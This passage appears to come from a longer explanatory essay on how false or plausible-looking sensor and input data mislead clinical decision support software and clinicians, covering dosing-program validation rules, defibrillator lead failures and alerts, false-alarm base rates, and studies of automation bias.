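Tucuxi-CDSS, a program published in November 2026, combines several of these remedies. It recommends drug doses from a patient's blood samples and dosing history, using a statistical model of how patients absorb and clear the drug. *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* (Rigamonti, Pétermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules that check the data before the model uses them. The team built the program partly for places with no dosing specialist to notice a bad entry, and a study of its use with tuberculosis patients is under way in Tanzania. The program is still a research tool and is not certified for clinical use.

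Each patient characteristic has a soft limit and a hard limit. If a model is valid for patients under 80, the soft limit might be 82 and the hard limit 110. A patient of 85 gets a recommendation with a warning, while an age of 115 produces an error message because it is probably a typing mistake. If a characteristic is missing, the program fills in a default, usually the population median, and warns that it has done so. Other rules check for doses outside the permitted range and samples dated before treatment began.

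Rigamonti and colleagues chose to have the software give a warning but still calculate a dose, because a refusal would leave doctors without help for the patients who differ most from those whose data were used to build the model. They concede that the warning may appear in a different part of the report from the recommended dose, so a doctor who reads only the dose will miss it. They propose moving the warning next to the dose.

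The program also compares each drug concentration with the range the model predicts for patients on the same dose. It issues a warning outside the 10th to 90th percentiles and a stronger one outside the 1st to 99th. Even with a perfect model and correct entries, one patient in five will trigger a warning. *Safety and Performance Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imatinib* (Pétermann, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2026) discusses narrowing the range to the 20th to 80th percentiles. That would catch more errors, but two in five patients with correct entries would then trigger a warning. Doctors might stop reading the warnings, or leave unusual patients on the wrong dose because their results looked like mistakes.

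The same study tested the program on 60 simulated patients taking imatinib, a cancer drug, and compared it with one human specialist. The team planted errors such as swapped dates, mistyped doses and mislabeled samples. The program detected 53% of the errors and the specialist 45%, but the program correctly passed only 83% of the sound cases, while the specialist passed all of them. The confidence intervals overlap widely.

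The gap in detection is smaller than it looks because six samples counted as usable for the program but as errors for the specialist, whose methods could not handle them. The following counts, inferred from the published percentages, exclude those six samples. The treatment results cover all 60 patients.

| | Program | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected, out of 36 | 19 | 18 |
| Sound cases flagged, out of 18 | 2 | 0 |
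| Patients with a recommended change in treatment, out of 60 | 51 | 20 |
| Patients within the therapeutic window afterwards, out of 60 | 33 | 22 |
| Patients moved out of the window by a change in treatment | 4 | 0 |

The therapeutic window is the range in which a drug is concentrated enough to work but not so concentrated that it is likely to be toxic. Only 13 patients were within it at the start, so the program did considerably more good than the specialist overall. But four patients who had been within the window left it after the program's recommendations. (The imatinib study counts five such cases for the program and one for the specialist, because it includes a patient who drifted out in both groups without any change in dose.)

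Rigamonti and colleagues attribute all four cases to bad input that the checks missed. The imatinib study supports this for three of them, which involved a sample wrongly described as taken after drug levels had settled, a rounded sampling time and a mislabeled sample. The fourth sample, according to the study, was correctly labeled and the program could validly use it. Other patients with the same kinds of error came to no harm, and Pétermann and colleagues suspect that chance played a part.

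The simulation involved no real patients, and the resulting drug levels stayed within a range that people generally tolerate. It also assumed that doctors carried out every recommendation, so nobody could overrule a bad one.

The specialist missed about as many errors as the program but recommended far fewer changes, which probably explains why none of the specialist's changes moved a patient out of the window. But this caution also left more patients outside the window. Narrower limits might not have protected the program's four patients, because a sample with the wrong time or label can still show an ordinary concentration.

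## False readings that look normal

A range check cannot catch a false reading if true readings often have the same value. If a patient's glucose is 290 and the sensor reports 150, limits that rejected the false reading would also reject every true reading of 150.

Some programs went further and treated a plausible reading as proof that the sensor worked. *Rule based diagnostic system with dynamic alteration capability*, a 1980s patent by Kemper, Lowenfeld and Fox, describes software that finds faults in electrical generators. One of its sensors measured radio interference from electrical arcing on a scale from 0 to 100. Under one rule, a reading between 1 and 99 established with full confidence that the sensor was working. Under another, any reading above 60 counted as definitely high. A sensor stuck at 80 would therefore have passed the check, and the program would have used its reading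 as evidence of arcing.

The program disregarded a sensor's high reading unless it had some confidence that the sensor was sound, and in this example the range check was the only source of that confidence. If the program had been more cautious and treated a reading within the range as no evidence either way, it would have ignored the sensor all the time.

A false but credible reading can come from the patient's movement, a damaged wire, the chemistry of a test or a defective sensor.

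### Movement that looks like a dangerous rhythm

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Moving an electrode also changes the voltage, and vigorous arm or leg movement can produce waves that resemble ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. A loss of signal can make it look as if the heart has slowed or stopped.

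DiMarco's *Clinical Consequences of ECG Artifact Mimicking Ventricular Tachycardia* summarizes 12 cases, described by Knight and colleagues (1999), in which patients had unnecessary tests or treatment because doctors mistook artifact for ventricular tachycardia. The apparent heart rate averaged 226 beats a minute, which is plausible for real ventricular tachycardia, so a limit on heart rate would not have exposed the error. Seven patients received intravenous drugs, and three had a catheter passed into the heart. Two received a blow to the chest, which doctors sometimes use to try to stop the tachycardia. One patient got a permanent pacemaker and another an implanted defibrillator.

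The recordings contained evidence of the mistake. Normal QRS complexes continued at a steady pace through the artifact, which would be very unlikely if the heart were really beating 226 times a minute. Doctors made these diagnoses, but a software rule that received only the number 226 would have had less information than they did. The series does not show how often artifact leads to treatment, because Knight's team selected patients who had already been through an unnecessary procedure.

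### A broken wire counted as heartbeats

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device under the skin that shocks the heart when it detects a life-threatening rhythm. An insulated wire called a lead carries signals from the heart to the device and the shock back to the heart. The device measures the intervals between heartbeats. To detect ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, it counts how many recent intervals were too short. The standard threshold in Medtronic's devices was 18 of the last 24 intervals.

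If a conductor inside the lead cracks, the broken ends can touch and separate as the patient moves, producing bursts of electrical noise. The device counts the spikes as heartbeats. Suppose a patient's heart is beating normally at 75 beats a minute, or once every 800 milliseconds, and the crack produces a spike every 200 milliseconds for five seconds. The device records about 25 intervals of 200 milliseconds, more than enough for it to diagnose fibrillation and prepare to shock a patient who may be wide awake.

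A shock can't repair the wire. If the noise continues, the program registers the dangerous rhythm as ongoing, and the device shocks the patient again. After the first shock, the standard setting required only 12 short intervals out of 16 to detect the rhythm again, so a repeat false diagnosis could come faster than the first.

Medtronic stopped distributing its Sprint Fidelis lead in October 2007 because of such fractures. In *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), it told doctors that about 268,000 of the leads had been implanted worldwide and that it had confirmed 665 fractures in returned leads. The true number was higher, because many failed leads never came back. About 90% of the confirmed fractures were in the conductors that sense and pace the heart. The rest were in the conductors that carry the shock, where a break could stop the device from delivering it.

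Medtronic had identified five deaths in which a fracture was a possible or likely contributing factor. The letter does not separate deaths after needless shocks from deaths after a failure to shock, so it is unclear how many involved a false reading.

Kallinen, Hauser and colleagues (2010), in *Lead integrity alert algorithm decreases inappropriate shocks*, followed 461 Sprint Fidelis leads at the Minneapolis Heart Institute. 52 of them (11.3%) had failed by January 2010, and failures became more common as the leads aged. One patient received 54 needless shocks.

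*Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* reports that needless shocks revealed about half of the defective leads of this model and another recalled one, the Riata, but that the leads found this way were only 0.7 to 3.6% of all those implanted. In two larger studies of ICD patients, most needless shocks were instead caused by a fast rhythm that began in the upper chambers of the heart. In those cases the device counts real heartbeats correctly but misjudges where they come from, so the fault is in the interpretation rather than the reading.

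### Test strips that react to maltose

In 2009 the FDA warned about glucose test strips that also react to maltose, another sugar. An enzyme in the strip reacts with glucose in a drop of blood and produces a small electric current, which the meter converts into a glucose reading. In the affected strips, the enzyme also reacts with maltose, so the meter counts both sugars as glucose. Blood normally contains very little maltose, but one type of dialysis fluid contains a starch-like substance that the body breaks down into maltose.

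Suppose a dialysis patient's glucose is 50 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, but maltose in her blood adds 150 to the meter's reading, so the meter shows 200. A program that recommends insulin above 180 would recommend it to a patient who urgently needs sugar, and the insulin could kill her.

The strip is undamaged and accurate for most people, but it gives a false reading for this patient because her blood contains something its design did not allow for. Because the error is systematic, repeating the test would not expose it, and neither would using a different meter with the same enzyme. A laboratory test that reacts only to glucose would show 50.

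### Sensors that read low

Continuous glucose monitors use a sensor worn on the body to measure glucose day and night. In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they gave readings below the true level. According to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* (2026), Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by January 7, 2026. These reports don't establish that the fault caused each injury or death.

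FDA does not name the cause, but the recall covers particular lots and no other Libre models, which suggests a manufacturing fault. Abbott's readers and phone apps were not affected. Patients can connect the sensors to insulin-delivery devices, but the recall notice doesn't attribute any of the harm to software in those devices.

As with the Verio Pro meter, a patient who sees a falsely low number may eat extra carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. Consider again a program that averages four readings and suggests more insulin when the average is above 250. If the patient's true glucose stays near 290 and the sensor reads 70 too low, the program might receive 218, 221, 220 and 221. The average is 220, so it makes no suggestion. (These numbers are invented, because FDA does not state how large the errors were.)

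In its description of the monitor, FDA advises users to base their interpretation on trends and several successive readings. This protects well against a brief disturbance, because one odd value stands out among its neighbors, but it doesn't help when a sensor is wrong by the same amount all day, because the false readings are consistent with one another.

Abbott advised patients to use a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor's readings did not match their symptoms or expectations. A meter is a good check, but the patient has to suspect a problem first. Because these monitors are intended to replace most blood glucose tests, many users would have had no routine second measurement to compare with the sensor's.

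### Why most alarms can be false

False readings cause false alarms, which can outnumber true ones even when the alarm is fairly accurate. For example, a hypothetical alarm for a dangerous heart rhythm has a *sensitivity* (the share of real events that set it off) and a *specificity* (the share of event-free periods in which it stays silent) of 95% each. If a hospital runs it over 10,000 monitoring periods and a real event occurs in 1% of them, it would produce about 95 true alarms and 495 false ones.

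Of the 100 periods with an event, 95 produce an alarm. Of the 9,900 without one, 5% also produce an alarm, which makes 495. The share of alarms that are true is

95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. The false alarms win because there are 99 times as many chances to make them.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
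| 100% | 95% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 95% | 99% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 95 | 10 | 91% |

Designers of monitors put so much effort into recognizing artifact because reducing how often it sets off the alarm changes the result a great deal, while catching every real event barely changes it.

The share of alarms that are false on real monitors is roughly similar to that in the top row of the table. *Integrating Physiological Data Artifacts Detection With Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Nizami, McGregor and Green, 2021) cites research in which more than 70% of alarms were false. That figure covers patient monitors in general, not only heart-rhythm alarms.

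Their own study tested four combinations of artifact-detection methods on oxygen alarms from 11 newborns in intensive care. With the best combination, 39% of alarms were false and the program missed about one real event in five (80% sensitivity). The study covered only 119 alarms, and none of the babies had a condition known to make an oximeter unreliable, such as shock or very poor circulation in the skin. A group that included such babies might well have produced more false alarms.

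Rule-based alarms can do much better when the event is common. In *Tracing the Progression of Sepsis in Critically Ill Children*, Bode, Schamer and colleagues (2022) tested rules that detect a blood-clotting disorder from laboratory results and diagnoses. They divided the hospital stays of 168 children into 337 blocks of time, and the disorder was present in 67 (20%) of the blocks. The rules raised 63 alarms, of which 55 (87%) were true. Their sensitivity was 82% and their specificity 97%.

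Now suppose the disorder were present in only 1% of blocks and the program were exactly as accurate. The share of true alarms would be

(0.01 × 0.82) ÷ (0.01 × 0.82 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 0.22

so nearly four alarms in five would be false. A hospital that installed the program on a ward with healthier children could see something like this without any fault in the rules. The 87% may also be slightly flattering, because pediatricians reviewed the false alarms and missed cases during the evaluation so that the team could improve the rules or correct the reference diagnoses.

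### Comparing a reading with other evidence

A program can detect a credible false reading only by comparing it with something else, most directly a second signal. If the ECG shows 226 beats a minute while the oximeter on the patient's finger shows a strong, regular pulse of 78, the ECG is probably wrong, because an electrode moving on the chest can distort the ECG but does not affect the light the oximeter shines through the finger.

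In the invented heart-rhythm example, suppose the program raises an alarm only if a second signal, with the same 95% sensitivity and specificity, also indicates an event. If the two signals err independently, both detect about 90 of the 100 real events (100 × 0.95²), and both falsely indicate an event in about 25 of the 9,900 other periods (9,900 × 0.05²). The share of alarms that are true rises from 16% to 78%, but the program misses about 10 real events instead of 5. As with the vote on the oxygen setting, the improvement is smaller if one disturbance, such as shivering, affects both signals.

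A defibrillator can make this kind of comparison through separate wires in the same lead. It normally counts heartbeats from a near-field signal, recorded between two electrodes close together at the tip of the lead. It can also record a far-field signal through the large electrode that delivers the shock. Noise from a crack in the sensing conductor should appear only in the near-field signal, while real fibrillation should appear in both. *Performance of an ICD algorithm to detect lead noise* (Beau, Greer and colleagues, 2016) evaluates an algorithm that checks heartbeats against the far-field signal before it accepts a dangerous rhythm.

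Evidence from another manufacturer's lead suggests that the choice of signal is sensible. *Remarkably high and accelerating failure rate* describes 422 lead failures, of which 267 (63%) showed up as noise or signals too fast to come from a heart. In 90% of those 267 patients, the noise was on the near-field channel. Comparing that channel with the far-field signal could expose much of the noise, though not noise that reached both channels.

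A program can also compare a reading with earlier and later ones. VM, for example, did not classify a patient's circulation as stable after a sudden jump in pulse or blood pressure. An alarm can also wait for later readings before it sounds. Nizami and colleagues describe a neonatal unit that lengthened the delay before an oxygen alarm from 10 to 20 seconds and shortened the averaging time from 10 seconds to 4. The unit then had fewer alarms for saturations of 80% or less, and nurses responded to more of them. Both settings changed at once, so the effect of each is unclear. The longer delay also suppresses alarms for real dips that last 15 seconds, so some of the missing alarms may have been true.

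Comparing a reading with recent values is a poor way to detect slow drift. *Lead Integrity Alert Triggered by T-wave Oversensing* (Aboud and Clair, 2020) describes a man whose defibrillator recorded each heartbeat as a spike of 5.5 millivolts when doctors implanted it in 2010. Eight years later the spike measured 1.3 millivolts, having shrunk gradually over the previous two years. A program that compared each day's reading with the previous day's might have found nothing odd, but a comparison with the original value would have shown a 76% fall.

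The heart also produces a smaller wave, the T wave, as it recovers from each beat. Once the main spike had become so small, the device began to count T waves as extra heartbeats, and the man eventually received a shock he did not need.

Software can also check a reading against what the body can do. Relias Media's *Should This Patient Be Cardioverted?* describes an ECG that in places appeared to show more than 300 heartbeats a minute, faster than the lower chambers of an adult's heart beat in any real fast rhythm. The patient was coughing, and the artifact vanished when the coughing stopped. This check would not have helped Knight's patients, whose false rates averaged 226 beats a minute.

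Limits on how fast readings change can catch errors that limits on the values miss. Glucose readings of 180 and 50 are both credible, but if the second comes one minute after the first, a disturbed sensor is much more likely than a real fall. Such limits would not catch the faulty Libre sensors, whose readings could rise and fall at a natural speed while remaining too low.

### How a defibrillator looks for a failing lead

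In August 2008, Medtronic released the Lead Integrity Alert, software that clinics could load into defibrillators already inside patients. It combines several of these comparisons to detect a failing lead, preferably before the patient receives a needless shock. According to Aboud and Clair, it monitors three signs.

| Sign | When it counts | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal impedance | well above or below a baseline calculated for the lead | a break or other change in the path of the current |
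| Brief runs of very fast beats | at least two runs with intervals under 220 milliseconds | bursts of noise that ended before the device gave a shock |
| Extremely short intervals | at least 30 under 140 milliseconds within three consecutive days | signals too close together to be separate heartbeats |

Impedance is the opposition to electric current, measured in ohms, and it usually rises when a conductor breaks. An interval of 220 milliseconds corresponds to about 273 beats a minute, and one of 140 milliseconds to about 429, well above the 300 that Relias Media gives as impossible for an adult. The device may occasionally record an interval this short for harmless reasons, which is presumably why the software waits for 30 such intervals.

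The impedance sign compares a lead's impedance with its own baseline, so it can detect changes that a fixed limit misses. In its 2007 letter, Medtronic advised doctors to set an impedance alarm at 1,000 ohms if a patient's usual value was 700 or less, and at 1,500 if it was higher. A patient's impedance could therefore rise from its usual 400 ohms to 950 without triggering the alarm.

When at least two of the three signs are present, the software requires more short intervals to detect fibrillation, for instance 30 out of 40 instead of 18 out of 24. It also sounds a 30-second tone from inside the patient's body and repeats it every four hours. Patients can't tell from the tone what is wrong, so Medtronic's manual for a later family of defibrillators tells doctors to have patients call the clinic whenever they hear one.

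The longer count gives noise more time to stop before the device reaches a diagnosis. At one spike every 140 milliseconds, a device needs about 2.5 seconds of noise to collect 18 short intervals and about 4.2 seconds to collect 30. It would therefore diagnose a three-second burst as fibrillation at the old setting but not at the new one. In true fibrillation with intervals of 200 milliseconds, detection now takes about 6 seconds instead of 3.6. The designers had to weigh that delay against the needless shocks.

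The alert uses evidence collected about the lead over days, then makes the device slower to act on that lead's signals. Unlike the far-field comparison, it does not classify individual bursts as noise or heartbeats. Medtronic states in an addendum to a device manual that the feature is not intended to withhold treatment for a true dangerous rhythm, so a long enough burst of noise can still cause a shock after the alert. The first burst from a newly cracked lead can also cause a shock if it lasts long enough to do so before the software has collected its evidence.

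### How well the lead alert works

Two studies of patients whose leads failed compared those who had an alert with those who did not.

| Study and measure | With alert | Without alert |
|---|---|---|
| Kallinen and colleagues: needless shocks were the first sign of failure | 4 of 23 (17%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Kallinen and colleagues: average needless shocks among patients who had any | 3.0 | 13.2 |
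| Lemmermöhle and colleagues: patients with needless shocks | 3 of 35 (9%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Lemmermöhle and colleagues: average needless shocks among patients who had any | 1.0 | 11.0 |

The Minneapolis study is the more direct test of Medtronic's software, since all its patients had Sprint Fidelis leads and Medtronic defibrillators. The study was not randomized, and the clinic loaded the software into every patient's device once it became available. The study therefore probably compares mostly earlier failures with later ones, and other aspects of care may have changed in the meantime. Still, the fall from 69% to 17% is large, and there is good reason to expect a fall given how the software works.

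The tone was less reliable than the detection. Eight of 25 patients whose device sounded the tone did not immediately hear or recognize it, although the clinic had demonstrated it to them and their families.

*Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks* (Lemmermöhle, Lackermair and colleagues, 2022) examined 94 lead failures at a Munich hospital. Its alert group combined several manufacturers' algorithms with remote monitoring, in which the device sends its data to the clinic. The study also grouped patients by how the failure was detected, so a patient whose failure was missed by an algorithm and found by a doctor at a routine visit may have counted as having no alert. That would make the alerts look better than they were.

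Impedance was the weaker sign of failure. In *Can we predict and prevent adverse events*, which covered 30 failures of the sensing conductor, the first sign was the count of extremely short intervals in 15, impedance in 12 and brief fast runs in 3. Poole, Swerdlow and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical performance of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead monitoring diagnostics*, found a bigger gap. Among 34 such failures, an alert that included false heartbeats detected 33, and an alert based on an impedance limit detected 9. A cracked wire may conduct normally whenever its ends touch, so a device that measures impedance once a day can easily miss the fault, but it records the noise whenever it occurs.

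Poole's team followed 4,942 patients with Medtronic defibrillators for an average of 19 months, with all the lead alerts switched on. The alerts detected all 48 lead failures. Two of the 34 patients with a failed sensing conductor (about 6%) received needless shocks.

Even so, only 48 of the 124 alerts (39%) came from a failed lead. Failures were rare, as in the invented alarm calculation, so even a high specificity left more wrong alerts than right ones. About 1% of the patients had a lead failure, and the other 76 alerts were spread over some 4,900 patients without one. If each of those alerts came from a different patient, the specificity was about 98.4%. Seventeen of the 76 were still useful because they reflected a possible failure or another problem with the lead or its connection. The other 59 had nothing to do with the lead, but none resulted in an unnecessary lead replacement.

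After the man whose heartbeat signal had faded received a needless shock, doctors set his defibrillator to require 30 short intervals out of 40. Two months later the Lead Integrity Alert sounded, although his lead was intact and its impedance had barely changed. The device was still counting T waves as heartbeats. When an early extra beat followed a T wave, the gap between them was under 140 milliseconds, and enough of these gaps produced the sign for extremely short intervals. The false beats also produced the brief fast runs.

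Two of the three signs were therefore present, but they had a single cause. Both come from the same stream of intervals, so anything that makes the device count extra beats can set off both. Only impedance is measured separately, and the two-of-three rule let the software issue the alert without it. Requiring all three signs would have prevented this false alert but would also have missed many real failures, since impedance seldom detected them in Poole's study.

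The alert correctly indicated that the device was misreading the heart, but the lead was not at fault. Doctors solved the problem by switching the device to measure between the electrode at the lead's tip and the shock coil, instead of between the tip and the nearby ring. The heartbeat signal rose above 6 millivolts, and the device counted no more T waves over the next nine months.

In the study by Poole and colleagues, the alerts caught only 13.6% of leads that had slipped out of place or pierced the heart wall, faults they were not designed to detect. Such a lead can have normal impedance and no noise even though its tip is in the wrong place.

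## Whether clinicians catch the error

A defibrillator delivers its shock without asking anyone. When software only advises, a person stands between the bad reading and the patient, and people who defend such software usually rely on that person. McCarthy did so when he assumed that a physician would know to treat the cholera patient's diarrhea. For sensor data, the defense has four premises:

- The clinician sees the reading behind the advice.
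- The clinician recognizes that the reading is wrong.
- The clinician has time to act before the patient comes to harm.
- The advice does not sway the clinician's judgment.

Bad input does little harm if all of these are true at the same time. If each held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the clinician would stop only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the errors, and about one in three would still reach the patient.

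### Whether the clinician sees the reading

Anyone who types a value into a consultation program sees it and has a chance to notice an error. A bedside monitor usually displays the number that its alarm rules use. Bedside protocols can be less transparent, because one recommendation may draw on several charted values, and an instruction to raise the oxygen to 60% may not show any of them. A device that treats patients automatically acts before anyone has looked at the data.

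A displayed reading can help clinicians catch an error only if they look at it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a screen that recommended drug doses. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made a third of them dangerous, but told the doctors that an AI system had produced them. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked at the dangerous recommendations 37% more than at the safe ones but did not look at the monitor or the chart any more than usual.

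The doctors had studied the monitor and chart before the recommendation appeared, so they could reject a dangerous dose because it did not fit what they remembered. This check works when the data are right and the advice is wrong, as in this experiment. If the monitor is wrong, the doctor has to go back and question its readings, and the eye-tracking data show no sign that strange recommendations prompt doctors to do this.

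### Whether the clinician recognizes the error

Clinicians, like programs, can recognize a credible false reading only by comparing it with other evidence, but they often have more of that evidence. They can see that a patient is shivering, and a therapist who has just turned up the oxygen knows that the charted setting is out of date. The premise that clinicians catch the error is therefore most plausible for consultation programs and bedside protocols, whose users have usually examined the patient. It is less plausible for a monitor that someone watches from another room.

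Doctors have an unusually good chance of catching errors in ECG readings, because they can examine the same tracing that the software analyzed. The machine produces a preliminary interpretation, and a physician confirms or corrects it. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm in the heart's upper chambers that can lead to a stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Two studies looked at patients whose ECG machines had reported atrial fibrillation. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* is by Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004). *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* comes from primary care in Sweden and also covers atrial flutter, a related rhythm.

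| Patients | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish study |
|---|---|---|
| Machine reported the rhythm | 1,085 | 988 |
| Machine was wrong | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Doctor did not correct it (share of wrong reports) | 92 (24%) | 36 (40%) |
| Inappropriate drug treatment followed (share of wrong reports) | 39 (10%) | 12 (13%) |

The doctors in Bogun's study corrected the machine's error for about three-quarters of the misdiagnosed patients. Among the rest, 39 received inappropriate drugs, 90 had unnecessary tests, and doctors gave 43 a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the machine's mistake. Bogun and colleagues recommend teaching doctors to recognize artifacts, which suggests that bad signals caused some of the errors. In other cases, the software may have misread a sound signal.

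The Swedish machines were wrong much less often, but the doctors corrected a smaller share of the errors. People may check reliable software less carefully, or primary care doctors may have less practice with ECGs. Two studies in different settings can't establish the reason. Even so, 3.6% of the Swedish reports were wrong and uncorrected, compared with 8.5% in the other study. Both studies started with patients whom the machine had labeled as having atrial fibrillation, so they can't show how often doctors notice cases the machine has missed.

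Physicians change some automated ECG reports before signing them. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared 159,630 reports from a rule-based program at a Los Angeles hospital with the versions that physicians finalized. The physicians had changed 31.3% of them. When the program reported an anterior infarct (damage to the front wall of the heart), they deleted the term 44.6% of the time. However, the study counted any change of wording and did not check whether the physician was right.

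The share of reports that physicians changed fell from 42% in 2011–2012 to 18% in 2023. The hospital installed newer versions of the program over those years, so the software probably made fewer mistakes, but the share would also fall if physicians had come to trust the program too much. Physicians with 16 to 23 years' experience changed 41.5% of reports, compared with 24.7% for those with less than 15 years and 28.4% for those with more than 36 years.

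*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) tested doctors in specialist training on ECGs and found that their confidence correlated poorly with how well they had read the tracing. The doctors who treated movement artifact as ventricular tachycardia also had the tracing in front of them.

### Whether there is time, and what false alarms do to it

A doctor using a consultation program can usually repeat a doubtful test before acting. Bedside protocols that change treatment in small steps also leave time to reconsider. An implanted defibrillator can collect enough short intervals to diagnose fibrillation in less than four seconds, which leaves a doctor no time to reconsider. Doctors can still miss errors when they do have time. They seldom have to start an anticoagulant within minutes, yet the errors in the ECG studies led to treatment.

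Errors are harder to catch in monitoring programs, because staff may have time to check any one alarm but not all of them. The hypothetical heart-rhythm alarm went off 590 times, and 495 of those alarms were false. At two minutes each, a nurse would spend almost 20 hours checking them, including 16.5 hours on false alarms. To make time for her other patients, she may finish her current task before responding, or glance at the screen from across the room and dismiss a familiar pattern. Eventually someone may widen the alarm limits or switch the alarm off.

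*Alarm fatigue* is the loss of response that follows many false or unimportant alarms. Shortcuts in responding are reasonable when five alarms in six are false, but a true alarm sounds the same as a false one. Suppose staff respond to half the alarms and can't tell which are true. If the program detected 95 of every 100 real events, staff would respond to only about 48. A less sensitive alarm that detected 80 would protect more patients if staff always responded to it.

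In its discussion of drug-interaction alerts, *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) cites research showing that clinicians disable or ignore warnings in 49% to 96% of cases. Some of those dismissals are correct because the prescriber has already considered the interaction, so the figures overstate how much protection patients lose.

Evidence that alarm fatigue leads to errors at the bedside is weaker. Sarioğlu and Amarat (2025), in *The Relationship Between Alarm Fatigue and Medical Error Tendency*, surveyed 250 intensive-care nurses in Ordu, Turkey. Those who reported more alarm fatigue also reported a somewhat greater tendency to make errors. The survey relied on self-ratings taken once, so it can't show that alarms caused errors or slowed anyone's response. Overwork, for example, might raise both scores. The neonatal unit that Nizami and colleagues described is more direct evidence,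 since nurses there responded to a larger share of oxygen alarms once there were fewer.

### Whether the advice sways the clinician

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can keep clinicians from catching the software's error even when they have the right data and plenty of time.

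*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) tested 105 residents, doctors in training, at teaching conferences. After hearing a short case, each took a handout from a concealed stack and interpreted the ECG. Some handouts included a computer interpretation that falsely reported acute ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, while others had no computer interpretation.

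The false report did not significantly change how the residents read the ECG, but it made them more likely to choose revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Of the residents who had the false report, 30% chose it, compared with 10% of those who did not. Even among residents who read the ECG as showing ischemia, the false report raised the share from 25% to 54%. Seeing their own conclusion in the report apparently made them more willing to act. The experiment used only one ECG and no real patient, but it suggests that studies that check only whether doctors read a tracing correctly may miss part of the harm.

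*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a 2026 breast-imaging simulation in which residents made 150 assessments with correct AI estimates of cancer risk and 150 with deliberately wrong ones. With the wrong estimates, they classified 62.0% of images correctly, down from 72.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. They chose the right management for 67.3%, down from 84.0%, a drop that is much harder to attribute to chance. Residents early in their training lost the most accuracy.

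Other experiments found a large effect on the reading itself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Read correctly with a correct suggestion | Read correctly with a wrong suggestion |
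|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of each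 group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so part of the 14 points may reflect help the physicians didn't get, not harm from being misled. The mammogram figures have the same weakness. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals did include a baseline, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

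*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later randomized trial of a remedy. In it, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light that the researchers derived from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of showing the benchmark accuracy from that of rating each recommendation. The rating is a kind of second opinion, and it would probably help less with a false sensor reading, because all the models would receive the same wrong number.

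The recent trials add to the evidence that bad advice can influence clinicians, but they used fictitious cases and language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident text may be more persuasive than older kinds of output, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly. A bare instruction from a rule-based program might therefore sway doctors less, but the older ECG experiment shows that a short computer statement can still sway them.

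A prescriber who is used to warnings may also take their absence as approval. Prictor describes a program at a large Korean hospital that warned about or blocked dangerous drug orders. Orders above the maximum dose became rarer, but nine still got through. Staff then found an error in the program, and no more appeared after they corrected it. The assumption that clinicians will catch the error is therefore in doubt for consultation programs, monitors and bedside protocols. It is irrelevant for a device that acts by itself, because nobody makes a decision based on its advice.

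### When the human check works

Clinicians can still be good at stopping bad advice. The doctors in the simulated ward said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically. Festor and colleagues put the share at 92% when they included requests for a senior colleague's opinion. In one scenario for each doctor, a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried to change the doctor's mind and succeeded only 5% of the time.

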